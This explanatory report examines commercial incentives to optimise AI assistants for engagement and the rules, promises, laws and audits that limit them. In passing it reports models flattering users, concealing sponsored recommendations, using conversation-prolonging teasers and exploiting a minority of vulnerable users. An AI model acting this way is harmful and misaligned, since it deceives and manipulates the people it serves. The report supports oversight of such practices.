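OpenAI's advertising managers say they put users' trust first, then value to users, then value to advertisers, and income last, according to Communicate Online's *As ads come to AI chatbots, OpenAI faces test of trust*. This ranking makes commercial sense because OpenAI's users could leave. Altman made the same point when he said that they would reject adverts like the one for insoles.

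But a company's need to keep users' trust only protects them from practices they can notice. In the experiment where an assistant tried to persuade people to choose sponsored books, 22% noticed any bias. OpenAI would lose goodwill within days if it showed an obtrusive advert, but it might lose none if its assistant leaned slightly towards buying things. Users also don't seem to object to adverts as such. In consumer research cited by the same article, roughly four in five were willing to accept them in exchange for free access.

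Competition has had mixed effects. Fortune (2025) reported that Google's Gemini app had grown from 450 million monthly users in July 2025 to 650 million, while visits to ChatGPT's website fell in November for the second time that year. Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s ‘Code Red’ Crisis Memo Teases New Model and Ads in ChatGPT* describes how Altman's "code red" in December moved staff to improving ChatGPT and postponed OpenAI's work on advertising. Fear of Google therefore delayed the adverts, at least briefly, but it had also led to Code Orange two months earlier, with its target for daily users. Competition forces a company to offer what people like, which may be speed and accuracy or warmth and agreement.

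The threat that users will leave also weakens with time, because someone whose assistant has remembered two years of projects, tastes and family details has to start again with a new one. The writer Cory Doctorow uses the term enshittification for a process in which a platform first attracts users, then turns to serving businesses and finally squeezes its users for money. The last step is much easier when users find it hard to leave.

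Business customers exert a steadier pressure against engagement. A bank that pays an assistant to check contracts has no use for flattery, and pays for every unnecessary paragraph. Serving such customers is lucrative. Anthropic, which concentrates on them, took in about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 1.7 times as much as OpenAI, according to Huxiu. The run rate of OpenAI's business income doubled in the same quarter. How much this helps ordinary users depends on whether they get the same model as businesses, since a company can sell banks a terse, exact version and give everyone else a charming one.

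Lawsuits make some of the harm costly to companies. By November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits, and the New York Times had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. After the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had killed himself, sued in August, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. It has since added alerts for parents and reminders to take a break during long sessions. A company that wanted only to maximise time spent would not add those reminders.

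Courts deal best with severe harm to an identifiable person, and such cases are a tiny share of use. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their chats. Users are unlikely to sue over milder harm, such as an agreeable assistant leaving them slightly less satisfied with their friends. Even where harm was severe, pressure to limit engagement was soon accompanied by pressure to increase it. In mid-October 2025, two months after the Raines sued, Altman announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and that ChatGPT could again behave more like a friend. Turley declared Code Orange the same month.

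## Which rules and promises limit optimising an assistant for engagement?

A rule can limit what a company rewards in training, which version of a model it releases, or only what the user sees. For example, a ban on training models for retention would not have stopped OpenAI's HH update, because OpenAI considered return visits only when choosing which version to release.

| Rule or promise | Training | Choice between versions | What the user sees |
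|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's promise on time spent | Excludes rewards for time, but not for return | Same | Same |
| OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for its models | Describes the behaviour OpenAI trains for; excludes revenue as an aim | No explicit limit | Covers replies, but not other features |
| Anthropic's constitution for Claude | Anthropic trains with it; it opposes unhealthy reliance | No explicit limit | Covers replies |
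| EU Digital Services Act | Company must assess and reduce risks, but may reward engagement | May require an assessment before release | Advert archive; suggestions without profiling |
| California's SB 243, on companion chatbots | No limit | No limit | Notices, crisis procedures, break reminders for minors |
| China's draft rules on human-like AI (December 2025) | Dependence may not be a design goal; training on chats needs consent | Dependence may not be a design goal | Reminder after two hours |

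### What "time spent" leaves out

On 16 January 2026, OpenAI published principles for its coming adverts, including "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." The programmer Simon Willison quoted the principles on answer independence and privacy on his blog, because his biggest concern was whether adverts would influence the replies (Willison, 2026).

Read literally, OpenAI's promise not to optimise for time covers rewards, launch decisions and features, but no other measure of engagement. OpenAI could keep the promise and still train its model on whether users return the next day, or choose the version that keeps the most subscribers. When Chai Research rewarded replies that users didn't reject, retention rose a good deal but conversations hardly lengthened. A company that copied this method could truthfully say that it hadn't optimised for time.

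In the August 2025 post that defended tracking return visits, OpenAI wrote that less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked, and that people whom ChatGPT helps will "decide to subscribe for the long haul". The post says OpenAI cares "more" about whether people did what they came for than about time or clicks, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to excluding time or clicks from training.

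The break reminders introduced that day are pop-ups that ask whether this is a good time for a break and offer two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". They affect only what the user sees, and the same model answers the next message whichever button the user presses.

It is also unclear how permanent the January promise is. When the advert trial began in February, OpenAI listed what "will always remain true": answers stay independent, conversations stay private and people keep control. Neither that list nor the core principles OpenAI repeated in a March update mention time spent. The omission doesn't withdraw the promise, however, and OpenAI restated it elsewhere the same month in different words.

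OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a commitment to optimise replies for the user's benefit and "not revenue or non-beneficial time-on-site". Excluding only "non-beneficial" time makes sense, since an hour of Spanish practice may be useful to the user. It also makes the commitment much harder to check, because someone has to decide which time was beneficial. If OpenAI judged this by whether people came back, the commitment would give it a reason to optimise for retention.

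### What OpenAI's models may not pursue

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave. In September 2025, OpenAI added a section called "No other objectives". In the October version (*Model Spec*, 2025), this section forbids the assistant to pursue "revenue or upsell for OpenAI" or for other makers of language models. It is a root-level rule, so users, developers and even OpenAI's own system messages can't override it. In one example, a user who is short of money asks about upgrading from the free plan, and the assistant should compare the plans and mention that the free one may be enough.

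This rule is about the model's goals, but a model can behave in a way that suits its maker without having that goal. If replies that end with a teaser score well in training, the model will write more teasers, just as GPT-4o flattered people because flattery scored well. The October text of the section didn't mention time on site. The commitment that OpenAI described in March goes further because it also covers what the company optimises for. It should rule out rewarding the model for advertising income, and arguably also choosing a version of the model because it earns more.

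OpenAI says the Spec covers the model, not the whole product, and doesn't describe the full training process. The Spec therefore can't settle whether a notification exists to help the user or to bring them back. OpenAI revises the Spec often. The latest update in its *Model Release Notes*, dated 18 August 2026, mainly concerns teenagers, false premises and the limits of what a model can do, and the summary mentions no change to the rule on revenue.

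Another root-level rule, "Respect real-world ties", addresses the worry about companionship more directly. The assistant may not have a relationship with a user that undermines their ability or desire to form relationships with people. If someone says they are lonely, it can be warm, but it shouldn't reply that talking to them makes it happy and that they are special. OpenAI added this rule in October 2025, the same month that Turley declared Code Orange and set a target for daily users. The rule and the target are compatible as long as growth comes from speed or accuracy, but they would conflict if a more affectionate version brought people back more often. OpenAI would then have to honour the promise it made after HH to let concerns about behaviour block a release.

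OpenAI's Model Spec makes avoiding sycophancy a default that users and developers can override. This is reasonable, because someone about to run a marathon may just want to be cheered on. The Spec compares the assistant to a conscientious employee who "shouldn't just say 'yes' to everything (like a sycophant)" and may politely object when a request goes against the user's interests.

The rules on sellers are looser than the rule on OpenAI's own revenue. Under the Spec, a shop that builds an assistant on an OpenAI model may tell it to steer customers towards the shop's products, and the assistant should obey. But the assistant must not quietly apply a developer's instructions in a way that would mislead the user, unless the developer has explicitly marked them as confidential. On the simulated flight-booking site, GPT-5.1 usually concealed the sponsorship when it raised a sponsored flight,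 which is hard to reconcile with this rule. OpenAI makes a stronger promise about ChatGPT itself, that it will never use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity. This rules out the kind of hidden instruction that Wu and colleagues tested, but not a preference learned through training with a reward model.

### How well the models follow the rules

OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. The document usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead of what the models do, and training sometimes teaches them behaviour that contradicts it.

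*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a test of how large the gap is. The test has 596 short prompts covering 225 clauses of the Spec, each with a note on what would count as compliance. GPT-5 Thinking, itself an OpenAI model, scores each reply five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and the reply passes if the median score is 6 or 7.

| Model | Replies that complied |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
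| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

Some of the improvement since GPT-4o is because the Spec changed after OpenAI trained the older models. Guo and Wolfe also warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because trivial and important clauses count equally. The two-point difference between GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Thinking amounts to about 12 prompts and could easily be chance.

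The test is useful because anyone can run it, but it is poorly suited to detecting a bias towards engagement. It averages fewer than three prompts per clause, all describing simple everyday situations. A model that treats 98% of people well and exploits the other 2%, as in the experiments by Williams and colleagues, could pass almost every prompt.

According to its release notes, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant on 16 March 2026 to reduce "teaser-style phrasing", such as "You'll never believe…". Two months after the promise on time spent, then, ChatGPT was using phrases well suited to prolonging a conversation. We can't tell why. OpenAI may have rewarded replies that people answered, or raters may have liked being offered more. Reducing these phrases counts in OpenAI's favour, though it may not have cost the company much, since extra messages in a free chat without adverts lose money.

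### A friend worth going back to

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends Claude to have, and says that it plays a crucial role in Claude's training. According to Fortune (2026), Claude uses the document's principles during training to criticise and revise its own replies, so Anthropic doesn't have to rely solely on human feedback. A passage about engagement can therefore affect the model's weights, unlike a break reminder.

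Claude's constitution says it's easy to build technology that serves people's short-term interests at the expense of their long-term ones. According to the document, Claude should hold people's attention only as a good friend who looks out for them would. People return to such a friend because the friend adds something to their lives, not because they feel compelled to.

This standard is better than time spent or return visits because it depends on why someone comes back, but it is much harder to measure. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. If someone has said they want to improve their own skills, Claude should be more careful about letting them depend on it. In both cases, Claude has to judge a person's interests from what they type. A student who asks for a finished essay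 at midnight may want to learn to write, or may only want to get the assignment done.

We also can't learn from the constitution how much weight Anthropic gives to other rewards that conflict with it. If users' ratings had a large weight, the passage on friendship might have little effect, just as the candid reply about the cereal café lost once thumbs up counted for enough. Anthropic has published evaluations of how far it has reduced sycophancy, but they test Claude's behaviour and don't show what Anthropic rewarded. Even with a description of good character, managers could still choose the version of Claude that keeps the most subscribers.

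### ChatGPT becomes a search engine in Europe

The European Union's Digital Services Act places its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. It is the first AI chatbot to come under the Act, as Schumacher reported in *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules* (2026). OpenAI had reported about 159 million monthly users, according to Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*.

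OpenAI has four months to comply, until January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. From then on, it must assess the systemic risks of its service and algorithms every year, including harm to people's physical and mental wellbeing, and take steps to reduce them. The maximum fine under the Act is 6% of worldwide turnover.

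The Act doesn't forbid OpenAI from rewarding its model for return visits. But if this made vulnerable people dependent on ChatGPT, OpenAI would have to identify and address the risk, and the Act lists changes to algorithms among the possible remedies. It is the only law discussed here that could force a company to change a training objective after finding that it did harm.

The duty could also affect the choice between versions. The law firm Slaughter and May says OpenAI must assess these risks before it introduces functions likely to have a critical impact on them. A new shopping agent might well qualify. It is less clear whether a slightly warmer version of the same model, such as HH, would. Slaughter and May expects the assessment to be harder for AI companies than for older platforms, because models change quickly and there is little guidance.

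The Commission called ChatGPT a hybrid service but designated it only as a search engine. *Between Search and Platform* (2026), a paper by two governance specialists at The Future Society, had proposed that ChatGPT was a hybrid of search engine and platform, citing its custom applications and persistent conversations as platform features. The designation matters because several of the Act's rules apply to online platforms but not to search engines. These rules prohibit manipulative interfaces, require platforms to explain the main factors behind recommendations, set basic requirements for labelling adverts, and ban targeting adverts with sensitive personal data. OpenAI labels its adverts even though those articles don't apply to ChatGPT as a search engine.

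Two other duties do apply to very large search engines. A company that uses a recommender system must offer a version that doesn't rely on profiling the user, and a company that shows adverts must keep a public, searchable archive of them. It isn't clear how the recommender duty would apply to ChatGPT, because the Act defines a recommender system as one used by an online platform. If it did apply, a user could ask for suggestions that don't use *m*, the stored material about them. Those suggestions would still come from the same *θ* as everyone else's, including whatever the model had learned from other people's reactions.

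The archive will list who paid for each advert and how many people it reached. This could help researchers check whether job adverts reach fewer women, but it won't reveal whether ChatGPT's answers have started to recommend more purchases. OpenAI began showing adverts in 31 European countries shortly before the designation, and people have already raised concerns with the Commission about how clearly it labels them and how it targets them.

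### European plans on addictive design

In February 2026 the Commission applied the duty to reduce risks to a feed, taking the preliminary view that TikTok had broken the Act through addictive design. It cited infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and TikTok's highly personalised recommender. ChatGPT has no infinite scroll, so a regulator would have to look at behaviour such as affectionate language, offers to continue and unprompted messages. This is harder to regulate because removing every offer of further help would make an assistant worse at its job, whereas removing autoplay only takes away a convenience.

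The Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law that would address addictive design more directly. The Commission consulted the public in 2025, and its 2026 work programme scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of that year. The European Parliament and national governments would then have to agree on a text, so the law won't restrict any assistant soon.

### Laws on companion chatbots

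California's SB 243, which the governor signed in October 2025, covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. That could include a general assistant as well as an app like Replika. The operator must make clear that the user is talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If the operator knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind them at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue.

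All these duties concern what the user sees. An early version of SB 243 also required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use. Legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill. A company can therefore comply with the law while training its chatbot to increase return visits, as long as it displays the notices and follows the crisis procedure.

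China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services in December 2025. The draft barred providers from making addiction, psychological control or the replacement of human company a design goal. It also required them to show users a reminder after two hours of continuous use, and to get separate consent before training a model on users' conversations.

In principle, a ban on a design goal applies to the training objective. But it depends on intention, and harmful dependence can arise without anyone intending it. Han and colleagues weighted predicted hearts in training because they wanted replies people loved. If some users had become dependent on the resulting model, an investigator would have found that the stated goal was to please people, not to addict them. The consent rule is easier to enforce, because a company either had permission to use a conversation or didn't.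 It limits the supply of training data, but a provider with enough consenting users could still reward any behaviour it chose.

The US Federal Trade Commission has so far asked questions but set no limits. In September 2025 it ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how their companion chatbots work, how the companies make money from engagement, and how they test for harm before and after release. The orders are for a study and are not accusations of breaking the law. The answers could include details the companies haven't published, such as whether they use return visits as a signal in training.

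The commission's 2026 investigation could have more serious consequences. CBS News reported in October that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. The commission reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Those subjects don't include engagement, although documents about safeguards may well discuss decisions to release a model.

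Under American consumer law, the FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a company that broke a voluntary promise not to optimise for time spent could face a case. A precise promise is easier to enforce. The FTC could check whether a company had kept a promise such as "We do not reward or select models for minutes of use", whereas a company accused of pursuing "non-beneficial" time could argue about what counts as a benefit.

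### What an auditor would need to see

Public tests examine replies, and very different rewards can produce the same reply. To verify a promise about training, an auditor would need the list of reward signals and their weights, and would then have to trace each signal back to its data. For example, a company might report that its reward is 50% accuracy, 20% safety and 30% "user satisfaction". If it trained the satisfaction model on conversations labelled 1 when the user came back within a week and 0 otherwise, then 30% of the reward is for retention, even though the list doesn't mention it.

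The list also has to include anything used to choose the model's training examples. Meta chose training examples for its characters partly by predicting whether users would write again. It didn't use that prediction as a direct reward, so an auditor who looked only at the rewards would have missed it.

A company that rewards approval because approval keeps people coming back is harder to audit, since its training records would contain no retention signal. The auditor would need to see why the company chose its signals, including any study of how each one relates to retention. Meta published such a study for hearts, but most companies would have to give theirs to the auditor.

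To check how the company chooses between versions, the auditor needs the launch criteria written before each A/B test and the results for all versions, including those rejected. Launches are informative when the measures favour different versions. Suppose that in eight launches, one version did better on return and another on accuracy, and the company released the version with the better return in seven. If it had chosen by coin toss, the chance of picking the version with the better return at least seven times would be only about one in 28. The auditor could reasonably conclude that return was deciding the launches, regardless of the written criteria.

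Launch records should also cover changes that don't involve a new model. In January 2026, OpenAI reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking reasons on its standard and light settings because it had observed that users preferred faster replies. It says such changes come from continuing experiments to balance quality and speed. Shorter reasoning may be right for most questions, but an auditor would want to know how much accuracy the company gave up and whether it measured return visits in those experiments.

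An auditor could test whether adverts have changed an assistant's answers by putting the same questions to versions from before and after adverts were introduced, with memory and adverts switched off. Raters who didn't know which version they were reading would count the replies that suggested buying something. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise as small as 10% to 12%, the auditor would need about 3,800 replies from each version. Testing successive versions of Claude, which has no adverts, would also help, because a similar rise there would suggest some other cause.

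Comparing ChatGPT with its older versions will get harder for outsiders as time passes. OpenAI removed GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the original GPT-5 models from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, four days after the advert trial began, and GPT-5.1 a month later. The February removals didn't affect developers' access, but a model that developers use may not behave exactly like the one in ChatGPT, which has its own system prompt. For a proper comparison, OpenAI would have to keep the old versions with their prompts and settings, and let an auditor run them.

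From January, the Digital Services Act will give some people the power to ask for much of this. The Commission can require OpenAI to explain the design, logic and testing of its algorithms. OpenAI will also have to pay for an independent audit every year and give the auditors access to relevant data. The auditors will check whether OpenAI has met its duties under the Act and any official codes of conduct it has joined, but not whether it has kept the promises on its website. Approved researchers studying systemic risks can also apply for data, subject to protections for trade secrets. The public will probably have to wait longer. The first platforms were designated under the Act in April 2023 and published their risk assessments in late 2024. On a similar timetable, ChatGPT's first assessment would appear in 2028.
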